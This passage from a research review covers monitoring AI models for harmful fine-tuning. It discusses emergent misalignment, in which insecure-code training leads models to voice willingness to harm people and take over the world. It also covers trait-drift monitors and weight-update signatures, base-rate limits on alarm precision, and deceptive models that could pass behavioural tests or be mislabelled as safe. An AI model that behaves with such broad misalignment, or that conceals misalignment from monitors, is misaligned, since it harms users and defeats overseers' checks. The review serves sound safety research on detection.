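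The clearest challenge to the idea of a single internal signal for harm comes from AI agents, which use tools as well as write text. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared harmful text with unsafe tool use. For unsafe tool use, they used 180 pairs of records. The messages and actions were identical within each pair, but one record's tool description lacked information needed to use the tool safely. For example, an agent passed a password to a tool whose two inputs were named only "u" and "p". For harmful text, they used 258 pairs of records from the same scenarios, with a harmful answer in one record but not the other.

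Averaging the differences in activations for each kind of risk gave two directions with a cosine similarity near zero through most layers. Noise alone does not explain this low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the same data had similarities of up to 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model. The tool-use direction also did more than detect missing text. At its best layer in Qwen3-4B, it ranked 98% of the pairs correctly, but only 54% when the missing information concerned a tool the agent never used.

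The two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, which could have made the directions less similar. Jiao and Anderson therefore ran a second test within one benchmark, with 250 cases of unsafe tool use and 69 of harmful text. After they removed the direction that separated all unsafe cases from harmless ones, the remaining signal for each risk detected that risk with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the other risk with an AUROC of only 0.30 to 0.37.

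That failure to transfer is weaker evidence than it looks. Let $d_T$ and $d_C$ be the average differences from harmless cases for tool use and harmful content. If the researchers computed the shared direction as an average difference too, it is proportional to $250d_T + 69d_C$. Once it is gone, the remainders $r_T$ and $r_C$ must satisfy

$$250r_T + 69r_C = 0$$

so $r_C$ is about $-3.6r_T$. The two remaining directions point in opposite ways whatever the model represents, and a detector for one risk would be expected to score below 0.5 on the other. The comparison across benchmarks, with its checks for noise and missing text, is the better evidence.

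These directions come from models reading records of an agent's behaviour, so they do not contradict the finding that different harmful answers depend on shared weights. But that finding may not extend to unsafe tool use, which Orgad and colleagues did not test. An agent can misuse a tool without writing anything that a model would normally refuse to write.

Jiao and Anderson could still train one probe to detect both risks by giving it examples of both. Their probe on Qwen3-4B averaged 80.7 across six benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes missed cases and false alarms. When they tested the probe on each benchmark without training it on that benchmark, the average fell to 62.6. A probe can therefore combine several known signals of danger and still do much worse on cases unlike its training examples.

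## Does harmful fine-tuning change a model differently from harmless fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning makes forked runs practical because researchers can train one copy of a model on harmful examples and another on harmless ones. Most of these experiments study emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour beyond a narrow harmful task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects then included statements about being willing to harm people and wanting to take over the world.

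One explanation is that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that different harmful datasets lead models to the same direction for general misalignment. With an extra penalty in training, a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but this solution has a higher loss and is less robust to small perturbations. The local learning coefficient (LLC) might detect such a difference, but both solutions are harmful, so we still wouldn't know how either compares with a harmless one.

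Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction from two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $r$, the rank, is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

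### Seven traits and one main axis

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored LoRA fine-tuning using activation directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the harmlessness direction, they gave a model 30 questions under five instructions to be safe and five to disregard safety, then took the average difference between the two sets of activations at one layer. They computed all seven directions before fine-tuning and kept them fixed.

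Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model. If $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation at step $k$ and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, with length 1, the drift in that trait is

$$\Delta_t^{(k)} = \frac{\left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)} \rVert}$$

Suppose the average activation starts with length 50 and moves 10 units against the harmlessness direction. The drift in harmlessness is then −0.2.

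Researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful answers, and school mathematics. Across the 48 runs, a single axis explained 78.6% of the variance in the final drift. Movement along this axis mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

Some of the 78.6% comes from the choice of traits, which weakens the evidence for a common direction of danger. The seven directions overlap, so almost any movement affects several of them at once. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced each run's drift with a random one of the same size, a single axis still explained about 54% of the variance.

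Harmless training also moved the models' activations along the axis. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on school mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the activations in the same direction but by different amounts. In the Mistral and Qwen models, harmless training moved the activations a shorter distance than harmful training did, and in a direction less closely aligned with the axis.

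Distance along the axis is a weak signature of harmful fine-tuning on its own, because a long harmless run can also move a model far. In runs of 626 steps on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on this distance went off at about 69% of checkpoints. Adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and adjusting the alarm for the number of steps removed nearly all of these false alarms.

### Monitoring new datasets

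Nghiem and colleagues then built a monitor for each model by training a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on all seven drift values. The monitor predicted how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers to 72 open questions unrelated to the checkpoint's training. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned.

The monitors were tested on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from three new datasets. The table compares predictions based on the seven traits with predictions based on simpler measures, using the same type of model for both.

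| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Distance along the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the change in weights | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Seven directions for traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. The advantage therefore comes from the choice of traits, not just from having seven numbers. Training loss and the size of the weight change gave weak results, as the renaming argument would lead us to expect.

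The test was easier than the error rates suggest. All 24 runs that became dangerous used bad financial or professional advice, which resembles the medical advice in the monitors' training data. The 12 runs that stayed safe all used number sequences, which Betley and colleagues had designed to cause misalignment but which had little effect on these models' activations. So the monitors mostly had to distinguish a large, familiar kind of change from a small one. Nearly half the checkpoints were dangerous, and the same error rates would be much less reassuring if dangerous checkpoints were rare.

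### Reckless and careful answers to the same prompts

Nghiem and colleagues also gave the monitors a harder test, using matched datasets. They started with a dataset about extreme sports in which every answer endorses reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They then trained each of the four models on 1,000 reckless answers and, separately, on careful answers to the same 1,000 prompts, with three random seeds and the same training settings. They did not refit the monitors.

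| Model | Misaligned answers after reckless / careful training | Rate predicted by the monitor | Drift from careful training, relative to reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% / 0.0% | 14.7% / 4.3% | about 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% / 0.0% | 16.3% / 3.4% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% / 0.5% | 6.4% / 2.5% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% / 0.0% | 16.3% / 0.6% | about 31% |

Careful stories also moved the models along the main axis, in Llama's case nearly three-quarters as far as reckless stories did. The monitors still predicted a rate below 6% at the end of every careful run and above 6% at the end of every reckless run, except for two of the three reckless runs in Qwen, the model that became least misaligned.

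Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitors missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and falsely flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. The six missed checkpoints had misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%. Each rate is based on 72 answers, so one answer changes it by 1.4 percentage points, and some of these misses may reflect noise in the labels.

This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning can change a model's internals differently from closely matched harmless fine-tuning. The two differed in the pattern of change across the seven directions as well as in the amount. But the researchers don't report matching the answers for length, and GPT-4o wrote the careful answers specifically for this experiment, so the monitors may have responded partly to length or style.

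The pattern also differs between models. When the researchers ranked the traits by how much each helped detection, the rankings for Llama, Mistral and Qwen hardly agreed, with a median correlation of 0.04. A monitor has to be calibrated on dangerous examples from the model it monitors. The monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints when the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the calibration data, and 68% when they also removed the reckless sports answers.

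### Comparing updates to the weights

The size of a weight update reveals little about its purpose, but its direction can reveal more. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained reference copies of a model on harmful answers only, on refusals only and on useful harmless tasks only. They averaged the weight updates from the harmful copies to get $\mu_C$, and combined the averages for the other two groups to get $\mu_N$. They then approximated any new update as $\gamma_C\mu_C + \gamma_N\mu_N$ and scored it by

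$$s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

An update with $\gamma_C = 0.6$ and $\gamma_N = 0.2$ scores 0.75.

In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score ranked training runs almost perfectly by their share of harmful examples, with correlations of at least 0.986. Bao and colleagues also trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, with harmful answers for one and refusals for the other. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.744 for the size of the update. Exposure to harmful questions can't explain this result, because both groups saw the same prompts. However, the refusals followed a fixed template, so they were also less varied than the harmful answers.

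Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model less safe. *DataShield* (2026) found that after such fine-tuning, models could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, but their activations had moved towards compliance. Orgad and colleagues found that training on an ordinary instruction dataset made models answer more harmful requests, though the increase was smaller in models that had been pruned first. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, even training on school mathematics pushed Mistral over their 6% threshold at nine checkpoints, and a monitor built without the mathematics runs missed all nine.

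Harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a developer who wants to know whether a model has become dangerous needs a prediction of its behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues' monitors provide one, while Bao and colleagues' score detects what kind of data the model trained on.

### Weight signals that did not replicate

Turner and colleagues suggested a simpler signature in 2025. They reported that emergent misalignment came with a sharp transition, visible in the size of the gradient and in a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues looked for these signals in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while fine-tuning it alternately on harmful and harmless financial advice.

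If $v_t$ is a vector of LoRA weights at step $t$, they measured turning by

$$\cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

This measure is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and 1 if they reverse. The weights turned sharply around step 200 of the first harmful phase, but the turn did not match the change in behaviour or recur when harmful training resumed. There were peaks and troughs in every phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient spiked clearly only when the dataset changed and near step 200, and Rao and colleagues considered the spike near step 200 spurious.

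The comparison between the turn at step 200 and behaviour is somewhat loose, because the weights came from runs with a single adapter and the misalignment rates came from runs with adapters throughout the model. But the turn's failure to recur is still a problem for anyone who wants to use such a turn as an alarm.

Rao and colleagues also found that an apparent change in alignment can come from a superficial property of the data, such as answer length. At first, training on 40 harmless examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then resisted further harmful training. But the harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again.

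These findings are compatible with the success of the trait monitors. Rao and colleagues tested whether misbehaviour coincides with sudden changes in gradient size and turning, which are both content-blind measures. Nghiem and colleagues instead measured positions along chosen directions and used labelled runs to learn which positions go with misbehaviour. Their own content-blind measures also did badly.

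How well a monitor works also depends on the model and its starting point. A random-forest monitor calibrated on the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 2.5 14B, the model Rao and colleagues studied. Recalibrating it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Nghiem and colleagues' monitors also failed on models that started out misaligned, as was the case when Rao and colleagues' realignment phases began. The monitors' success in other settings therefore gives little reason to expect a reliable signal through repeated cycles of harmful and harmless training.

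### Misalignment after the skill is learned

A difference in timing could be a signature even if harmful and harmless changes look alike inside the network. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein trained copies of 12 open models (4 to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code and, for comparison, other copies on secure code. They tested both with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as emergently misaligned only if the insecure-code copy did significantly worse than the secure-code copy.

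Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. To see when this happened, Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much of the insecure-code skill each model had learned:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{start}} - C_{\text{end}}}$$

where $C$ is a score for the security of the model's code. If the score falls from 90 to 30 over training, progress is 93% when it reaches 34.

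In the seven runs that became misaligned, models had learned an average of 93% of the skill (range 75% to 100%) by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, this checkpoint came at step 8 of 40. Developers could therefore often stop training early and keep most of the skill.

The gap may be smaller than it appears, because a real difference can be too small to reach statistical significance. It also depends on the training data. Bad medical advice caused misalignment in all 12 models, on average after 38.6% of training. No early stopping point both prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is close to what their test measures, while insecure code is further away.

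The researchers describe two patterns, in which a model either masters the task first and generalises later or learns the task and the broader behaviour together. Performance on a separate truthfulness test fell significantly in 13 of the insecure-code runs. The fall came late in 11 of these, but in one Llama-3.1-70B run it began before the model had made measurable progress on the task.

A late change in behaviour after the task score has levelled off would be a reason to test a model again. But such a change doesn't necessarily indicate danger, since the late change in grokking is an improvement. A harmless habit, such as giving unusually short answers, might also spread to other subjects only after a model has learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned copies of the model on secure code, which controls for general damage from fine-tuning, but their experiment doesn't measure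 when harmless habits spread.

*Emergent Misalignment* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint of fine-tuning and found a different order of events. Hallucination rose about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour when the model was trained on medical data, but malicious behaviour did not follow the rise in hallucination on mathematics data. Monitoring hallucination would therefore have given early warning on the medical data and a false alarm on the mathematics data.

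### Do activations change before behaviour?

In some experiments, harmful training can be detected in a model's activations while its answers still look normal. In *CANARY* (2026), Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into otherwise harmless training data. The method compares activations before and after fine-tuning, uses a sparse autoencoder to remove features related to style, and measures the size of what remains. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it detected training sets containing 1% harmful examples with an AUROC of 1.000. Harmful answers appeared only once the share of harmful examples reached 7.5%, even when Parekh amplified the difference between the two models. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens produced no signal (AUROC about 0.5).

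An exploratory experiment with two small Llama models found a similar gap between internal and behavioral change. When 5% of the training data was bad medical advice, activations moved 28% as far as they did when all of it was, but tests of the models' answers showed little effect until the share reached at least 50%. However, the shift was measured against only one model trained on good advice. Two such models would also differ somewhat, so part of the 28% could be ordinary variation between training runs.

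The gap also depends on how sensitive the behavioural test is. Parekh's test used 30 prompts. If 3% of a model's answers were harmful, 30 answers would include no harmful ones about 40% of the time, since $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$. Parekh's method also did much worse in a retest by Bao and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Parekh's harmless persona concerned law while the harmful advice concerned medicine, so subject matter could account for some of the contrast.

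Both experiments varied the share of harmful data and found that activations respond to smaller shares than answers do. That doesn't mean the activations change earlier during a training run. Nghiem and colleagues compared the timing within 24 runs, and their alarm went off before behaviour crossed the danger threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, too short to be a useful warning.

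Some of the relevant structure exists before harmful training begins. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Activations from the pretrained model, before it was trained as an assistant, also predicted this. These predictions could help developers choose which questions to test, but they reflect a susceptibility that exists whether or not anyone trains the model on harmful data.

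### From deliberate to unprompted danger

These experiments probably show more about how training activates a tendency that models already have than about how the tendency forms. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt took a direction for a misaligned persona from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that both models inherited a common representation from pretraining, before the fine-tuning that these experiments observe.

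The training method can also reverse the internal change. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned and its activations moved towards the misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, produced only 0.3% misaligned answers on the same data and moved the activations slightly away from the persona. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, at a rate of about 24%, and steering the model away from the persona direction during that training raised the rate to about 50%. A direction that indicates danger in one setting may therefore not help prevent it in another.

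Nghiem and colleagues found more consistent results for fine-tuning on bad advice. Full fine-tuning and LoRA moved activations in similar directions (cosine at least 0.91). But full fine-tuning reached its final drift within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, and monitors calibrated on LoRA missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. The researchers leave open whether the same pattern would appear in reinforcement learning, where a harmful tendency could develop without harmful examples to imitate.

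Deliberately misaligned models also tend to show their misalignment when asked ordinary questions, and researchers use those answers to label the checkpoints. A model that concealed its misalignment would be labelled safe, and a monitor trained on such labels could learn to classify its internal state as safe. Nghiem and colleagues say they did not test hidden backdoors or evaluation-aware behaviour.

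Their monitors also need a safe starting point, because they measure drift from the original model. When the original model was already misaligned, a monitor calibrated on a safe model never raised an alarm. A recalibrated version flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous, at thresholds of 5% and 10%. Danger that formed during pretraining would cause the same problem, because it would already be part of the baseline.

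## How precise can an alarm be when dangerous and useful structure overlap?

Nghiem and colleagues built trait monitors that, in their main test, caught 98.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A developer who receives an alarm also needs to know its precision, which is the probability that it is correct. Precision depends on those two rates and on how common dangerous checkpoints are. Overlap between dangerous and useful structure also sets an upper limit on precision that a better detector of the same structure can't raise.

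### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose a developer monitors $N$ checkpoints, and a share $\pi$ of them, the base rate, is dangerous. A monitor with detection rate $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$ then raises $s\pi N$ correct alarms and $f(1-\pi)N$ false ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In Nghiem and colleagues' test, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous, a base rate of 46%. The table uses the error rates from that test and varies only the base rate.

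| Base rate | Correct alarms per 100,000 checkpoints | False alarms per 100,000 checkpoints | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 45,172 | 1,080 | 98% |
| 1% | 982 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |

The formula can also be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The last fraction is the odds of danger before the alarm, and the alarm multiplies those odds by $s/f$, about 49 here. If only one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous, even this strong signal raises the odds only from 1:999 to about 1:20.

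For half the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show that a monitor meets this standard, the developer would need about 3,000 independent safe checkpoints with no false alarms, because the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate after $n$ such checkpoints is about $3/n$. Nghiem and colleagues had 251 safe checkpoints, and these were not independent, because all 468 checkpoints in the study came from 36 training runs.

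False alarms also add up over a run. Pythia-1B has 154 released checkpoints. If each had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in a harmless run would be $1 - 0.98^{154}$, or about 96%. But neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so false alarms would probably cluster in fewer runs.

Nobody knows how often ordinary training runs at AI companies produce dangerous models. To estimate this base rate, researchers would need a reliable way to identify dangerous models, which would itself reduce the need for the alarm.

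### Lessons from computer security and ecology

Computer security specialists met the same problem in intrusion detection, where software watches a network for attacks among an enormous number of ordinary events. *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas lecture, gives an example. If attacks make up 1% of traffic and the detector correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of ordinary traffic, about 92% of its alarms are false.

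Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that because attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system more than its ability to catch attacks does. In an earlier version of the paper, Axelsson (1999) put the necessary false-alarm rate at around 1 in 100,000 and allowed that this might be unattainable. Even at that rate, a detector that catches every attack reaches 50% precision only if at least one event in about 100,000 is an attack.

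Ecologists can choose how large a change in a population should count as a warning. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days before the tipping point, but the false-positive rate was above 50%. Even if such an alarm detected every collapse, it would less than double the estimated odds of one. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the false-positive rate was about 10% and the detection rate was at most 65%. If one population in 20 were heading for collapse, about a quarter of the alarms at this higher threshold would be correct.

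Warning signals can also miss a collapse. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed this in fairly simple ecosystem models. A system near a tipping point recovers slowly only from certain combinations of disturbances, so an ecologist who measures the wrong quantity sees nothing unusual. Choosing the right one takes detailed knowledge of the approaching collapse, which ecologists often get only afterwards. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know how a danger would appear inside a network can't assume a 98% detection rate for it.

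Measured error rates may not carry over to practice either. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* notes that researchers usually test warning signals on simulations and laboratory populations whose fate they already know. A conservation manager must decide how much change in a species is alarming without knowing what will happen to it. Most of the fine-tuning experiments have the same advantage as the laboratory studies, because the researchers chose the harmful data themselves.

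### A limit that better detection can't remove

Some false alarms occur even when the detector correctly identifies what is inside the network, but all these calculations treat false alarms as detector mistakes.

Suppose an alarm perfectly detects a certain kind of structure, such as a mechanism for tracking what someone else believes. If only a share $q$ of the checkpoints with this structure are dangerous, the alarm's precision is $q$. For example, suppose 20% of all checkpoints have the structure, 5% of those are dangerous, and no checkpoint without the structure is dangerous. The alarm then catches all the dangerous checkpoints, which are 1% of the total, but it also goes off for the 19% that have the structure and are harmless. Its precision is 5%, and better detection of the structure can't raise it because detection is already perfect.

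Most measurements are less clear-cut than the presence or absence of a structure. Let $X$ be the value of a signature, which can combine many measurements, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous if its signature has the value $x$. An alarm goes off for some set $A$ of values, so

$$\text{precision} = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(X) \mid X \in A\right] \le \max_x \eta(x)$$

Precision is an average of $\eta$ over the values that set off the alarm, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

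The table shows an invented example with 10,000 checkpoints, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Signature value | Dangerous checkpoints | Safe checkpoints | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 7,920 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 30 | 1,782 | 1.7% |
| High | 60 | 198 | 23.3% |

No alarm that uses only this signature can have a precision above 23.3%. An alarm that goes off only for high values reaches that limit but misses 40 of the dangerous checkpoints. If it also goes off for medium values, it catches 90 dangerous checkpoints, but its precision drops to 4.3%.

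A related limit applies to the error rates themselves. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of values. The detection rate is the probability of $A$ among dangerous checkpoints, and the false-alarm rate is its probability among safe ones, so

$$s - f = P(X \in A \mid \text{dangerous}) - P(X \in A \mid \text{safe}) \le \mathrm{TV}$$

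In the example, the distance is 0.70. The alarm for medium and high values achieves this, with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$. Even with the distributions this far apart, the alarm's precision is only 4.3%, because safe checkpoints far outnumber dangerous ones.

If the two distributions are identical, the distance is zero and no useful alarm exists. Every choice of $A$ then gives $s = f$, and the formula for precision becomes

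$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + s(1-\pi)} = \pi$$

If the alarm uses only content-blind measures in the case of the paint chart and the poison chart, a developer who investigates the alarms will find danger no more often than by picking checkpoints at random.

A similar problem occurs in ecology, where Jäger and Füllsack found false warnings in systems with no critical transition. Better data on such a system would make the signal clearer, but the alarm would still be false.

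These limits hold for a given signature, and a new measurement can raise them by separating cases that used to look the same. Nghiem and colleagues report two fine-tuning runs of Llama 3.1 8B that both ended at about 0.49 on the study's main axis. The run on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers, which they count as safe, and the run on risky professional advice gave 29.2%. Even an elaborate model could not have separated these runs using only the distance along that axis, but the runs differed in their full pattern across seven traits.

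### Is the structure dangerous, or its use?

The value of $q$ depends on what "dangerous" describes. If it describes the structure, such as a model's knowledge of how a virus enters a cell, every model with this knowledge counts as dangerous. Then $q$ is 1 and a perfect detector of the knowledge never gives a false alarm, though it also goes off for every model that is good at biology. If "dangerous" describes the use, $q$ is the share of uses that do harm. If 50 of every million conversations that draw on this knowledge did harm, $q$ would be 0.005%.

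With hazardous knowledge, further measurements during training can do little to raise such a low $q$, since the harm depends largely on who will ask and why. But whether a model uses its knowledge of other people's beliefs to mislead them depends partly on the model's own tendencies, which must have some basis in the network. Another measurement might therefore separate models that tend to deceive from models that merely could. This means an alarm for deception has more room to improve than one for hazardous knowledge, even though clear examples of deception are much harder to collect.

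Even a behavioural definition of danger requires a cut-off. The Llama run on insecure code counts as safe because 4.0% is below Nghiem and colleagues' threshold of 6%. With a threshold of 3%, both runs would count as dangerous, and an alarm that flagged both would be correct.

The right definition of a correct alarm depends on what the developer would do in response. A company that restricts access to any model with expert knowledge of viruses can count the structure behind that knowledge as dangerous, even though most users are harmless. A company that would abandon a training run needs to know whether the model is likely to do harm. The same alarm may have a precision of 95% under the first definition and close to zero under the second, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

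### Using an alarm to decide what to test

An alarm that is usually wrong can still save a lot of testing. At a base rate of 0.1%, a developer who tested checkpoints at random would need about 1,000 tests to find one dangerous checkpoint. The developer would need about 21 if they tested only the checkpoints that the trait monitor flagged. Out of 100,000 checkpoints, they would thoroughly test about 2,100 and miss two of the 100 dangerous ones.

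Nghiem and colleagues propose using their monitor to trigger more resource-intensive tests of behaviour. It uses only activations, so the model doesn't have to write any answers and nobody has to judge them. Most of the work is calibration, which developers can reuse for later training runs of the same kind.

Whether an alarm is worth following up depends on the cost of the response. If $p$ is the alarm's precision, $H$ the harm that acting on a correct alarm would prevent, and $C$ the cost of acting, then acting pays on average when

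$$pH > C$$

At 5% precision, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented when the alarm is correct is more than 20 times the cost of acting. Running a few hundred more test questions easily meets this condition for any serious danger, but abandoning a long training run might not.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations that cover large parts of an attack from beginning to end. For a biological attack, researchers could ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with a model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. This would be too expensive to repeat for 2,100 checkpoints. A developer could more realistically start with the internal monitor, run automated questions on the checkpoints it flags, and save the simulation for the few that still look worrying.

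Behavioural tests work less well if the model can recognise them. Suppose a deceptive model passes the follow-up test 80% of the time. The monitor and the test together then catch only about 20% of such models, although the monitor alone catches 98%. If harmless models always pass, a pass lowers the probability of danger only from 4.7% to 3.8%, so it should reassure the developer very little. Nghiem and colleagues chose to monitor activations instead of answers partly to reduce this problem, but a behavioural test at the next stage reintroduces it.

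Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to disable or ignore a detection system, according to the University of Texas lecture. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the system useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a middle course, in which policies specify how long to wait before responding.

A developer could wait to see whether the next few checkpoints also set off the alarm. This would filter out false alarms caused by random noise, but not those caused by the model learning something harmless that resembles a danger, because the resemblance would still be there at the next checkpoint. Waiting also takes time, and the trait monitor's warning came, on average, less than one training step before the bad behaviour.

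### Combining signals

Two alarms can be much more precise than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose a developer adds a second monitor that catches 90% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flags 5% of safe ones, and acts only when both go off. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to $0.02 \times 0.05$, or 0.1%, and the detection rate to $0.982 \times 0.9$, or 88%. If 0.1% of checkpoints are dangerous, precision rises from 5% to 47%.

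This result depends on the two monitors' false alarms being independent. If the second monitor also flags every safe checkpoint that the first one flags, the false-alarm rate stays at 2% while the detection rate still falls, so precision drops from 4.7% to 4.2%. Two probes trained on the same examples could easily share mistakes. A probe and a behavioural test are more likely to make different mistakes, but a harmless model trained on virology textbooks might set off both.

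The developer could instead act when either monitor goes off. Detection would then rise to 99.8%, but the false-alarm rate would reach 6.9% and precision would fall to about 1.4%. This rule suits a first stage in which an alarm leads only to tests that take little effort.

In the ecological study of population collapse, combining data on the organisms' traits with counts of their numbers reduced false positives and increased true positives at a threshold of two standard deviations. At one standard deviation, the trait data made little difference to the false-positive rate. Howe's experiments with small transformers showed a clearer improvement. Requiring signs of both the mechanism and the behaviour removed the false alarms in runs where induction could not form. In both cases, the researchers already knew which event they were trying to predict.

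### General capability as the trigger

If dangerous abilities mostly arrive along with useful ones, developers could stop looking for a separate signature and instead impose stricter conditions on any model above a certain level of general capability, whatever it had learned. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that could serve this purpose.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should share a measure called perplexity and use it to inform common safety standards. Log-perplexity is a pretrained model's average loss on text it has not seen, so a lower value means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and a value of 0.7 means about 50%.

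OpenAI published values for its own models for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the value fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The data cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

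Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the value reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and thinks current tests may not cover them. At the recent pace, going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about eight months. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of being tested and current auditing methods to become less effective. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

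The argument for this trigger is that nobody has to know the danger in advance. A limit on capability applies to any threat that needs a more capable model, including unfamiliar ones that a probe for deception can't detect. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, although some of them advanced the frontier.

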